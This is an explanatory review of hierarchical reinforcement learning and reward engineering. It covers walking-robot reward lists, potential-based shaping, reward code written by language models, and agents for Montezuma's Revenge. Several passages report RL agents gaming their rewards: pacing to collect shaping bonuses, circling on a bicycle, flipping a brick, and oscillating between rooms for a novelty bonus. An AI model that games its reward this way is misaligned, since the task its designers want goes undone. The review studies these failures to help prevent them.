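# Hierarchical reinforcement learning without hand-specified subgoals, and what it changes about reward engineering

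## Why sparse rewards are hard to learn from, and what a hierarchy is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. After each step, the agent receives a number, the reward, rather than being shown the right move. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to increase the long-run sum of these rewards. Researchers have used it to play board and video games, steer stratospheric balloons and control robots.

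The rule that produces the number is the reward function, and a person usually has to write it. The easiest one to write rewards only completion of the task, for example by giving a robot 1 when it has delivered the parcel and 0 at every other moment. A reward that is zero except at rare events is called sparse. It specifies what the designer wants and little else, but it is very hard to learn from. Designers usually add terms by hand until the reward is dense, which means the agent gets some reward for measurable progress at most steps. Choosing, weighting, testing and repairing these terms is called reward engineering, and it is slow and error-prone.

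Hierarchical reinforcement learning is another approach to the problem of sparse rewards. It splits the agent into two levels. A manager every so often sets an intermediate target, or subgoal, and a worker chooses individual actions to reach it. In early systems, people supplied the subgoals. Many later systems learn them, some directly from camera images. How much work this saves the person who writes the reward function, and what effect that person's mistakes have, depends on who chooses the subgoals and what each level is rewarded for.

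### States, actions and returns

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state *s*, such as the position of every piece on a board. The agent picks an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on *s* and *a*, and the reward function returns a number *r*. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. (A robot with a camera sees only part of the state, so its policy has to work from what it has observed so far.) The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards from now on:

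G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 a hundred steps away counts as about 0.37.

Most methods also learn a value function. The value V(s) of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy, and the action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action *a* first and then keeps to its policy. Values let the agent judge a move before the episode ends. Under the Bellman equation, the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. The agent uses this relation to learn. After each step, it moves its estimate for the old state towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward it just received and s′ is the new state. Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, applies the same update to action values and assumes the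 agent takes the best available action at s′.

With a sparse reward, nearly every *r* is zero. If the estimates also start at zero, each update leaves them there, so the agent learns nothing until it first reaches the reward, however long that takes.

### Finding the reward at all

Sparse rewards cause two separate difficulties. Exploration is the problem of finding the reward, and credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions earned it. An agent can face one without the other. If one button out of a billion gives an immediate reward, the only difficulty is exploration. When two beginners play a board game that always has a winner, every game produces a reward, but it is hard to tell which of the eighty moves led to it.

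Random exploration can take years to find a sparse reward. Suppose a task takes 24 steps with 4 possible actions at each, and all 24 choices must be right. An agent that acts at random succeeds about once in 4²⁴, or 3 × 10¹⁴, tries. At a million tries a second, the first success would take about nine years on average. Real tasks are usually more forgiving because many sequences of actions succeed, but the expected number of tries still grows exponentially with the number of steps that matter.

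Now suppose the agent has a worker that can already reach any of 8 subgoals in 8 steps, and the task requires choosing the right three in order. A manager that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 8³ = 512 tries.

The improvement comes entirely from limiting the manager to a shortlist of eight subgoals. Longer strides would not help without it. Eight steps with four actions allow 4⁸ = 65,536 different action sequences, and a manager that had to pick among all of them, three times over, would have odds of one in (4⁸)³ = 4²⁴. These are the same odds as for the flat agent, which uses a single policy to choose a primitive action at every step. Somebody or something has to draw up the shortlist, and if it lacks a subgoal that the task needs, a manager confined to it cannot succeed.

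The calculation also assumes that the worker is already skilled. A worker that starts by acting at random produces a particular eight-step sequence about once in 65,536 tries, so finding eight such sequences takes about half a million tries, and more if the worker must manage them from many starting points. That is still far fewer than 3 × 10¹⁴. The worker can do this practice before the agent has ever received the task reward, the reward for what the designer actually wants, but it needs a separate reward to learn from.

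### Knowing which actions earned it

Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the second difficulty to Marvin Minsky, who pointed out in 1961 that each success has a vast number of internal decisions behind it. In their example, an agent has two actions in every state, and its first choice alone determines whether it reaches the rewarded square. Its later actions also appear in the record of a successful episode, but they deserve none of the credit. An agent can also do the right thing early and see no benefit from it. For example, picking up a key is worthless if the policy never goes on to open the door.

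Discounting makes distant rewards even harder to learn from. If a reward is 3,000 decisions away and the discount is 0.99 per decision, its discounted value is 0.99³⁰⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The difference in value between a good first action and a useless one is far smaller than the errors in any learned value function. For a manager that makes one decision every 8 steps, the same reward is only 375 decisions away. With the same discount per decision, the factor is 0.99³⁷⁵, or about 0.02, which is small but large enough to learn from.

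That comparison depends on how time is counted. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) discounts a behaviour that lasts *k* steps by γᵏ, so both levels discount at the same rate per step. Each eight-step decision then carries a factor of 0.99⁸, about 0.92, and 375 of them multiply out to 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ again. The figure of 0.02 holds only if the manager discounts once per decision. That is equivalent to a discount of about 0.9987 per step, which gives distant rewards more weight, and a designer could give a flat agent the same discount.

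The remaining advantage of a hierarchy is a shorter chain of decisions. In the simplest form of value learning, information about a reward travels back one decision per update, and each estimate depends on the next. The information therefore travels back through 375 decisions faster than through 3,000, with fewer places for errors to build up. Flat agents can get some of the same benefit in other ways, such as updates that look several steps ahead, so the advantage is one of degree.

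### Managers and workers

The manager-worker scheme dates to Dayan and Hinton's 1993 paper *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, which modelled its system on a fiefdom. Under its central rule, reward hiding, a worker receives a reward only for reaching the subgoal its manager set. It gets that reward even if the larger task fails, and gets nothing if it misses the subgoal but completes the larger task by luck. The top of the hierarchy learns from the task reward.

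Reward hiding helps early in learning, when the manager's choices are mostly bad, because the worker can become good at getting to places even while the manager is sending it to the wrong ones. In effect, the scheme turns one sparse reward into many small problems with frequent rewards. However, the worker will pursue a pointless subgoal just as much as a useful one.

A companion rule, information hiding, limits the information available to each level. The manager observes the situation only in as much detail as its own choices require, and the worker receives its subgoal without the larger purpose it serves. This makes each level's problem smaller. But Dayan and Hinton acknowledged that what happens next may depend on details hidden from the manager, and that in the worst case this leaves the manager's problem with no solution.

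They tried the scheme on a 32 by 32 maze containing a barrier and a hidden goal. They divided the maze repeatedly into quarters, with a manager for each region at every level. A controller at a middle level was a worker for the level above and a manager for the level below. It could order a move north, south, east or west at its own scale, or a search of the current region. A level updated its action values only when the levels below had carried out its order, because otherwise it would have credited the order with a result that the order did not produce.

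The feudal system started more slowly than ordinary Q-learning because it wasted many actions on orders that were impossible or that the lower levels could not yet carry out. After a while, it learned to reach the goal much faster. Dayan and Hinton saw a similar pattern when they moved the goal. The system was slow to stop searching the old spot, but it could then use what it had already learned about getting around the maze. The larger the maze, the sooner the feudal system overtook Q-learning. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either method and advised care in interpreting the results.

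Dayan and Hinton drew the regions in the experiment themselves, so the system learned to choose among subgoals that they had specified. They called the division into quarters fairly arbitrary, but noted that the system would do badly if the regions were not contiguous. They also noted that at some squares it learned to go north when south was better, purely because of where the dividing lines fell.

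Not all later systems kept reward hiding. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), describes some systems that give the worker a mixture of the task reward and the goal reward (the reward for approaching or reaching the subgoal), and others that train both levels on the task reward alone. According to the survey, no one has yet examined these trade-offs thoroughly.

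### Options

The other common way to describe a hierarchy is as a set of options. Sutton and colleagues define an option by three components:

- an initiation set, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy, which selects actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

Their example is opening a door. The option can start wherever a door is present, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends when the door is open. A higher-level policy chooses among options much as a flat policy chooses among actions. A primitive action is an option that lasts one step.

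The two vocabularies overlap almost completely. A worker given a subgoal is running an option that can start in any state and ends when it reaches the subgoal or after a fixed number of steps. However, an option does not require a subgoal or a reward, so a hand-written routine for docking a robot with its charger is also an option.

Sutton and colleagues showed the effect on credit assignment in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. They supplied eight options, two per room, each of which takes the agent to one of the room's exits, along with accurate predictions of where each option leads. They computed values by repeated sweeps over the grid. With primitive actions, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per sweep, so most cells still had a value of zero after two sweeps. With the hallway options, values spread room by room, and two sweeps gave the best route from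 every cell.

The goal in that test was a hallway. With the goal in the middle of a room instead, planning with the hallway options alone could never fully solve the task, because those options lead only to hallways. Restoring the primitive actions fixed this, and by the fourth sweep the values were close to correct throughout. The learning experiments showed the same pattern. Options brought the agent to the goal much sooner, even on its first attempt, but when the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent that had only hallway options did worst in the long run. It reached the goal by chance, while moving from one exit to another.

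### What a hierarchy buys and what it costs

Klissarov and colleagues say hierarchies help with both difficulties of sparse rewards. For exploration, the agent can aim at subgoals that are nearer than the task itself, and it can keep going in one direction for many steps, where a flat agent would pick a new random action at each step. For credit assignment, it can judge a few large decisions before looking for the mistake inside one of them. Skills learned for one task may also transfer to another, and planning over long stretches of behaviour needs fewer predictions, so fewer errors accumulate. They also list interpretability as a possible benefit, because a person can follow "reach the stairs" more easily than a series of joint forces.

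These benefits depend on whether the hierarchy suits the problem. For any Markov decision process, some policy over primitive actions is optimal, so options cannot raise the best achievable return, and a restricted set of them can lower it. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot whose fixed door-opening skill doesn't include the unusual push and jiggle needed to open a stuck door. The robot fails, whereas a flat agent might eventually have found the motion. A badly matched hierarchy can also slow learning or worsen exploration. They think hierarchical agents typically give up some final performance to learn from less experience, which is worthwhile when the agent couldn't have found the best policy anyway.

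The task reward is still sparse in a hierarchy. The 1-in-512 manager has an easier search than the flat agent, but it still has to find the reward. In the feudal scheme the manager still learns from the task reward, and Klissarov and colleagues warn that if this reward is too rare to train the manager well, the manager may set subgoals that teach the worker nothing useful.

When both levels learn together, the manager's records of what happened after it chose a subgoal go out of date, because the same subgoal produces different behaviour as the worker improves. If the agent also has to discover its subgoals, the discovery can take more experience and computation than a flat agent would need to solve the task outright, which Klissarov and colleagues call a common pitfall. The extra experience and computation are easier to justify for an agent that will face many tasks and can reuse the subgoals,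 or for one that can start from recorded data or a pretrained model.

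## Dense rewards written by hand: walking robots and reward shaping

Even a robot that only has to walk forward can need ten reward terms. Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* to argue for Director, their hierarchical agent that learns its own subgoals from camera images.

### Ten terms for walking forward

The robot they have in mind is a Unitree A1, a four-legged machine that weighs about 12 kg and has three motors in each leg. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained it to walk in simulation and then ran the resulting policy on the real machine with no further training. It crossed sand, mud and tall grass without a failure in their trials, and got down the steps on a hiking trail 70% of the time. Its reward at each step is a weighted sum of these terms:

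| Term | What enters the sum | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | forward speed, capped at 0.35 m/s | 20 | walk |
| Lateral movement and rotation | minus squared sideways speed and squared turning rate | 21 | keep straight |
| Work | minus the size of joint torque times joint movement | 0.002 | save energy |
| Ground impact | minus the squared change in the forces on the feet | 0.02 | step softly |
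| Smoothness | minus the squared change in joint torques | 0.001 | avoid jerks |
| Action magnitude | minus the squared size of the action | 0.07 | keep commands moderate |
| Joint speed | minus squared joint speeds | 0.002 | avoid thrashing the legs |
| Orientation | minus squared roll and pitch | 1.5 | keep the body level |
| Vertical motion | minus squared vertical speed | 2.0 | avoid bouncing |
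| Foot slip | minus the squared speed of any foot on the ground | 0.8 | keep a grip |

Torques, forces and angles come in different units, so a term with a weight of only 0.002 can still matter. The weights determine how much of one term offsets another. For example, the reward for going forward stops increasing at a speed of 0.35, where it is 20 × 0.35 = 7 per step. Turning at 0.58 radians a second, about 33 degrees a second, brings a penalty of 21 × 0.58², or about 7, which cancels that reward. With ten terms, the weights set 45 such trade-offs, one for each pair.

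Even with the right weights, the robot learned to stay in place when Kumar and colleagues trained it on the full sum from the start. Almost any joint movement incurred a penalty, and its early flailing earned little reward for forward speed, so it scored higher by doing nothing. The supplement to *RMA* describes the same collapse as learning to fall, presumably because a fall ends the episode and the penalties with it.

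To remedy this, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the last eight terms by a factor *k* that started at 0.03, and after each training iteration they replaced *k* with *k* to the power 0.997. The penalties reach half strength after about 540 of the 15,000 iterations and nine tenths after about 1,170, so the robot can learn to move before it has to move well. Somebody also has to choose the starting factor and the exponent.

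Kumar and colleagues also kept some terms out of the reward by changing the simulated ground. An earlier system had used extra rewards to make the robot lift its feet and withstand pushes. Kumar and colleagues replaced those rewards with training on uneven terrain, where a robot that drags its feet will trip, though somebody has to design that terrain.

Only the first two terms concern where the robot goes. The other eight concern how it moves, which limits what learned subgoals could replace.

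### Reward lists in 2025 and 2026

Five years later, most of the lists are no shorter. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), which also trains a quadruped, has fourteen terms, of which five are rewards and nine are penalties. Many closely resemble those in the table above, such as the penalties on foot slippage, joint torque and a tilted body. But this reward also prescribes a gait, which Kumar and colleagues had left the robot to learn. Its largest weight, 10, is on a term for moving certain feet together and others out of step, and is twice the weight on following the commanded speed. Two more terms set targets for how long each foot stays in the air and how high it rises.

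Humanoids tend to need more reward terms. The walking reward in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has 17 weighted terms, plus a separate safety reward. Arm posture, leg posture, stride length and soft landing each have their own term. The weight on moving the legs symmetrically is 3, equal to the maximum weight on forward speed.

*SSR* (2026) reports 22 reward terms for a humanoid that climbs stairs and crosses gaps using a depth camera. Twenty concern locomotion, one rewards placing the feet on solid support, and one rewards moving like a human. The formulas also contain hand-set constants, such as a target body height of 0.68 m, a target air time of 0.4 seconds and a minimum distance of 0.22 m between the feet.

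A footnote to that list describes a fix to the foothold term, which estimates how much of the sole has ground beneath it by comparing heights under the foot. On a continuous slope, these heights differ even when the foot is well supported, so the formula can score a good step as a bad one. The designers therefore turned the measurement off on slopes and gave the full foothold reward there.

The extra terms do seem to help. Without the foothold term, the robot in *SSR* walked more aggressively and had the lowest safety scores of the versions compared. Without the style term, it used about 452 watts on average to climb stairs, compared with 381 with it. The complete system succeeded in all 20 real-world trials on ordinary stairs in each direction, and once walked 1.3 km over varied ground in 40 minutes without a reset. A long reward function can work very well, but it takes a lot of labour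 to write and can go wrong in many places.

These counts are a rough guide, since one designer may write as two terms what another writes as one. Some researchers are also reducing the number of terms. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, say that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, and that this makes tuning difficult and training brittle. They add a term only when they find they need it, and end up with fewer than ten. These cover following the commanded speed and direction, lifting the feet, keeping the feet parallel and uncrossed, staying near a default pose, staying upright, acting smoothly and not falling. Much the same list works on two humanoids and with three learning algorithms.

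Seo and colleagues could drop reward terms partly because other parts of the set-up have the same effect. They mirror the training data left to right, which encourages a symmetric walk without a symmetry reward. They end the episode whenever anything but a foot touches the ground. Like Kumar and colleagues, they start the penalties low and raise them during training. A full training run takes 15 minutes on one graphics card, so testing a change to the reward is quick.

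Recordings of people can also replace much of the list. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained Boston Dynamics' Atlas and the smaller Unitree G1 with about three hours of motion capture. The robot first learns to copy the recordings, then practises a mixture of copying them and following speed commands, including commands that the recordings hardly cover. For comparison, the researchers also trained a policy without human data. Both policies had the same kind of reward for following commands, but the one without human data needed roughly fifteen other terms, from foot yaw to joint acceleration. The policy trained on recordings used only four penalties in their place when it practised following commands. It matched the other policy on robustness and responsiveness and moved much more naturally.

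Even so, the first version had a flaw that appeared only on hardware. The G1's ankles were too stiff, so the real robot stumbled when a foot landed at an unexpected angle. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by making the simulated ground rougher, without changing the reward.

### How shaping fails

Reward terms that describe how the agent should walk are part of what the designer wants. Designers add other terms only to help the agent find the task reward, a practice called reward shaping. The agent can easily get more reward from these shaping terms than from doing the task.

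Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, ten steps from a goal that pays 10 and ends the episode. The designer adds 1 for every step towards the goal but forgets to subtract anything for a step away. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking straight to the goal earns about 9.6 from the hints and 9.1 from the goal, or 18.7 in total. Stepping forward and back for ever earns 1 on every second step:

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50

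The agent therefore does best by never arriving. A larger prize would solve the problem in this corridor, but it would have to be about 49, or about 499 if the discount factor were 0.999. So whether the reward function is safe depends on the discount factor, which is a setting of the learning algorithm.

The forward term in the quadruped's reward avoids this mistake, because forward speed is negative when the robot backs up. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) made the mistake in the first experiments of *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they rewarded a simulated rider for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away. The rider circled near its starting point, collecting the reward on one half of each circle and losing nothing on the other.

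*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017) describes a different problem, which involved no loop. Popov and colleagues wanted a robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another, so they rewarded the height of the brick's bottom face, which usually rises when the brick is lifted. The arm instead learned to flip the brick over, which raised the bottom face without picking the brick up and placing it.

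### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem more promising. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor, a natural choice for Φ is minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting (γ = 1), a step from distance 5 to distance 4 then earns a shaping reward of −4 + 5 = 1, and the step back earns −5 + 4 = −1, for a total of zero. The shaping rewards around any loop sum to zero because the agent ends at the potential it started from.

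With γ = 0.99, the two steps earn 1.04 and −0.95, and their discounted sum is about 0.1. That looks like a leak, but it gives the agent no reason to keep circling. Add up the shaping rewards along any path:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, at the same discount, so these terms cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent cannot change where it started. From ten steps away, the shaping rewards add up to exactly 10 whether the agent walks to the goal or paces forever. The agent that walks to the goal also gets 9.1 for reaching it, so its total reward is higher.

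(The sum works out this way only if the state that ends an episode has potential zero, as the goal does here. If a fall ended the episode somewhere else, a remainder would be left over, and the agent could influence it by choosing where to fall.)

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any change to the reward other than adding a difference of potentials or rescaling by a positive factor may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known shaping bugs to hints that are not differences of potentials, and gave methods for building potentials from distances and from subgoals.

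Under this rule, even a bad potential will not change which policy is best, but the agent won't necessarily find that policy any sooner, and someone still has to choose Φ. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that a learner that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping but starts with the potentials added to its action values. So the potential acts as a first guess at how good each state is. The ideal guess is the true value of each state under the best policy, which a designer could write down only after solving the task. With that potential, the best action always has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent need only look one step ahead.

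Designers usually fall back on distance, which can mislead the agent. If a wall stands between the agent and the goal, the way round may begin with steps away from the goal, and a potential based on straight-line distance discourages them. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, raises the same problem with hierarchical agents, many of which reward the worker according to its straight-line distance to the subgoal even though a straight path rarely exists. Zhang proposes recording which states the agent has moved between and using that record to learn a better measure of closeness. The basic form of this method roughly doubles training time, and the method assumes that most moves can be undone.

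Potential-based shaping is also of little use for most of the terms in a walking robot's reward, because it cannot change which policy is best. The penalties on work, impact and slipping are meant to change that. Without them, a lurching gait that reaches the same speed would score just as well. Potential-based shaping is meant for task rewards that are already right, but much of reward engineering for robots is deciding what the task reward should be.

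### How people write reward functions

Most designers work by trial and error. They usually write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does, then adjust the reward and train again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth and colleagues (2023) report that 92% of the reinforcement learning practitioners they surveyed used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

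Booth and colleagues suspected that this procedure tailors the reward to the algorithm the designer is using. They tested the idea in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one place and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. The true measure of success is the fraction of time the agent is not hungry. Dense rewards for this task assign a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

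Booth and colleagues trained agents on many such rewards and found that a reward that worked well with one algorithm, or one set of learning parameters, could work badly with another. They then asked 30 experts to design rewards for the task, and again found rewards that suited the algorithm being used better than the task. A published reward function may therefore work badly when reused with a newer learning algorithm.

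The experts also made a more basic error. They tended to reward each situation according to how good they judged it to be, but the agent maximizes the sum of rewards over time. If being hungry but not thirsty earns a fairly high reward because it is halfway to eating, an agent may do well by staying beside the water and collecting that reward at every step. The situations are ranked correctly, yet the best policy under these rewards never eats. This is the same problem as in the corridor example.

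Published work has similar faults. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues reviewed reward functions from research in leading venues. They developed eight sanity checks that need only the reward function and some arithmetic, with no training, and found flaws in nearly every reward function they could check.

One of the checks is to calculate how much risk a reward function tolerates. Suppose a reward function gives 10 for a completed trip, −10 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. It favors driving over staying parked as long as fewer than half of all trips end in a crash, even though the crash penalty looks strict. An agent that crashes on 40% of its trips, for example, still averages 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. (The numbers are an illustration, but the method is theirs.) The calculation takes a minute, whereas watching a trained agent may never reveal the problem,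 because a capable agent in an easy simulator rarely crashes anyway.

### Reward code written by language models

Since trial and error consists largely of writing short pieces of code and reading training logs, researchers have handed it to language models. Ma and colleagues (2023) built the best-known system of this kind, *Eureka*. They gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a sentence describing the task, and asked for a reward function in Python. Each round then went as follows:

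1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learner trains a separate policy on each.
3. A fitness function, which a person has written, scores the trained policies on the task itself.
4. GPT-4 receives the best candidate along with a summary of how each of its terms behaved during training, and writes 16 revisions.

GPT-4 can base its revisions on the summary. If one term barely changed during training, the agent probably couldn't affect it, so GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. GPT-4 can also shrink a term that was much larger than the rest.

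Ma and colleagues ran the search on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. This is strong evidence that a language model can take over drafting and tuning rewards. The comparison somewhat favours the model's rewards, because the search uses 80 training runs (five rounds of 16 candidates) and selects its winner by the same fitness score used in the comparison.

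A person still has to write the fitness score. It can be much simpler than a dense reward because it is only used to evaluate a finished policy, not to train one. For a running robot, it can be little more than speed. But the search can then select a policy with a flaw that the score doesn't measure, such as an ugly or destructive gait. Ma and colleagues therefore also tried replacing the score with comments typed to GPT-4 by a person watching the robot.

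*REvolve* (2025), by Hazra and colleagues, takes that approach further for tasks where good behaviour is hard to put into a formula, such as driving and humanoid walking. The language model writes the reward terms and their weights. People compare videos of the trained agents throughout the search, and their preferences determine which reward functions survive to the next round.

Rewards for real robots must also account for safety, because a reward that scores well in simulation can produce movements too violent for the hardware. *DrEureka* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used a language model to prepare policies for physical machines, including a quadruped that balances on a yoga ball. The researchers added safety instructions to the prompt, and the model turned these into reward terms, but a person had to know to include them.

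## Montezuma's Revenge: from hand-picked subgoals to discovered ones

Researchers don't need to write a reward function for a video game, because they can use the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game, players score points very rarely, so researchers have long used it to test ways of coping with sparse rewards.

### The first room

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through a pyramid of rooms, collecting treasure and avoiding deadly obstacles. The first level has 24 rooms. The first room contains several ladders, a moving skull, a key and two locked doors, and the key is the nearest source of points. To get it, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the explorer must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump onto a raised platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump to avoid an enemy and climb one more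 ladder. The key is worth 100 points, and opening a door with it is worth another 300.

The deep Q-network (DQN) was the first well-known agent to learn many Atari games from the screen alone. It is a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network to estimate action values, and it explores by occasionally choosing a random action. On Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0 after 200 million frames of training. Gorila DQN, a version that ran on many machines in parallel, averaged 4.16 points, or about one key every 24 games.

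DQN's score of zero probably reflects how little it learned from the few times it reached the key, as well as poor exploration. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out that even an agent acting at random finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps. At four frames to a step, 200 million frames should therefore include a hundred or more successes. They add that later flat agents reliably reached about 2,500 points with no special exploration method.

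### h-DQN: choosing from a list of objects

*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) uses a manager and a worker to tackle the first room. Both are deep Q-networks, so the system is called h-DQN.

An object detector built for the game picks out candidate subgoals such as the key, the doors and the ladders. The manager receives the last four screens and chooses one of these objects. The worker receives the same four screens and an image that is blank except for a mark at the object's location. It moves the explorer until the explorer reaches the object or the episode ends. An internal critic checks whether the explorer has reached the object and, if so, rewards the worker. The manager's reward is the points scored in the meantime, and it then chooses again.

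The worker never receives the game score, as in the reward hiding of the 1993 feudal system. The manager discounts once per subgoal rather than once per step, so a door three subgoals away loses very little of its value.

Kulkarni and colleagues trained the two levels in two stages. For the first 2.3 million steps, the manager chose objects at random while the worker practised reaching them. Both levels then learned together for about 2 million more steps. The worker took fewer random actions when pursuing an object as its success rate for that object rose.

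The agent first mastered easier targets, such as the middle ladder and the right-hand door, and then the key and the ladders at the bottom of the room. The manager also learned to choose the key more often. By the end of training, the agent usually collected the key and opened a door, earning about 400 points per episode.

These 400 points depended on people, who supplied the object detector, the idea of practising how to reach objects, the reward for reaching them and the two-stage training schedule. Burda and colleagues also list h-DQN among methods that use special access to the game's memory, although Kulkarni and colleagues describe only a custom detector.

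Even so, specifying these subgoals takes less knowledge than shaping a reward. The designer doesn't need to know that the key matters, because the worker is rewarded for reaching any object and the manager learns from the score which objects are worth reaching. Separating the rewards also guards against the mistake in the corridor example. A flat agent with an added reward for reaching objects could keep collecting it by going back and forth between two ladders, but the manager in h-DQN earns no points for sending the worker back and forth.

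Kulkarni and colleagues also ran a small test that needed no detector. The agent starts next to the left end of a row of six states, and the episode stops when it reaches that end. It earns 1 if it visits the far right first and 0.01 if it doesn't. Half of its attempts to move right send it left. Ordinary Q-learning converged to the 0.01 reward. The hierarchical learner, which could choose any of the six states as a subgoal, averaged about 0.13. The best possible average is about 0.21, since an agent that always tries to go right reaches the far end only one time in five.

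Using every state as a subgoal is practical with six states but impractical when each state is a screen full of pixels. Kulkarni and colleagues wrote that, to handle the full game, an agent would still need a way to discover objects automatically, along with a short-term memory and the ability to abandon a subgoal partway through.

### Flat agents with exploration bonuses

Two years later, Burda and colleagues did much better with a flat agent that received an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. The simplest such bonus depends on how often the agent has seen each screen, but there are so many possible screens that most would appear at most once.

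Burda and colleagues instead used two neural networks to measure how familiar a screen is, a method they call random network distillation. One network has random weights that never change, so it always converts a given screen into the same list of numbers. The other learns to reproduce those numbers on the screens the agent has visited. Its error is small on screens like those it has trained on and large on new ones, so the error can serve as the bonus.

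Predicting an arbitrary target avoids a problem with earlier bonuses, which rewarded an agent for failing to predict what would happen next. Such an agent can get stuck watching anything random, such as static on a television. Burda and colleagues saw this happen when they tried a bonus of that kind. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, a standard precaution against agents that memorize a sequence of moves, so near the boundary between two rooms the agent couldn't predict which room it would be in next. It went back and forth between them, collecting a bonus that never ran out, and scored only 400.

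With random network distillation, the agent averaged 8,152 points after about 2 billion frames. The same learning algorithm without an exploration bonus averaged 2,497, and the average human score is 4,753. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Even when Burda and colleagues withheld the game score and trained the agent on the bonus alone, it reached more than half of the rooms. It scored points along the way by collecting the keys it needed to open doors to new rooms.

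However, the agent rarely finished the level. The level has six doors but only four keys, each of which works once, and the last room lies behind two doors. The agent must therefore leave some easier doors shut and give up the points for opening them. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for those points, and the agent saved enough keys only by luck. Burda and colleagues conclude that their bonus works for short-term decisions but not for choices that need coordinating over a long time. A manager should help with this kind of problem, but h-DQN never got far enough to test that.

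The exploration bonus is one more reward term, and it also encouraged behaviour that nobody wanted. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it kept jumping back and forth over a skull and moving between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous moments remained unfamiliar because they are hard to reach.

Later flat agents scored higher still. *Agent57* (2020) reports an average of 9,352 points. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports 12,437 points after 1 billion frames for an agent called MEME. In that comparison, Agent57 scored about 200 points after 1 billion frames and 8,666 after 90 billion.

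### Go-Explore, with and without knowledge of the game

The highest scores come from Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) describe in *First return, then explore*. They argue that exploring agents commonly fail in two ways. An agent may forget how to return to a partly explored area after switching to another, or it may fail to get back because it keeps trying random actions on the way.

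Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It picks one, returns there without exploring, and then tries random actions. To keep the archive manageable, it groups similar screens into cells and stores the best route it has found to each. Returning can be instant because an emulator can save and reload the game. This exploration stage produces sequences of button presses that may fail if anything changes, so a second stage uses the best ones as demonstrations to train a policy that can cope with random disturbances.

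Scores for Go-Explore vary enormously depending on what people told it about the game and whether it could reload saved games:

| What defines a cell | How the agent returns to it | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| A shrunken greyscale copy of the screen | Reloads a saved game | 43,791 |
| Room, position, level and keys held | Reloads a saved game | 1,731,645 |
| Room, position, level and keys held | A trained policy plays its way back | 97,728 |

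Only the first version works without knowledge of this game. For the other two, people chose the relevant quantities and, according to Ecoffet and colleagues' 2020 preprint, wrote small classifiers to read them from the screen. In the version that scored 1.7 million, they also added rules that favoured returning to cells with more keys, higher levels or unexplored neighbours. These additions raised the score about fortyfold, past the human world record of 1.2 million. Knowledge of the game does not help every method this much. Ecoffet and colleagues report that an agent with a count-based exploration bonus and the same description of the game scored 12,240.

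Ecoffet and colleagues also caution that Agent57 was tested under easier, mostly deterministic conditions, so its score of 9,352 is not directly comparable with their own scores.

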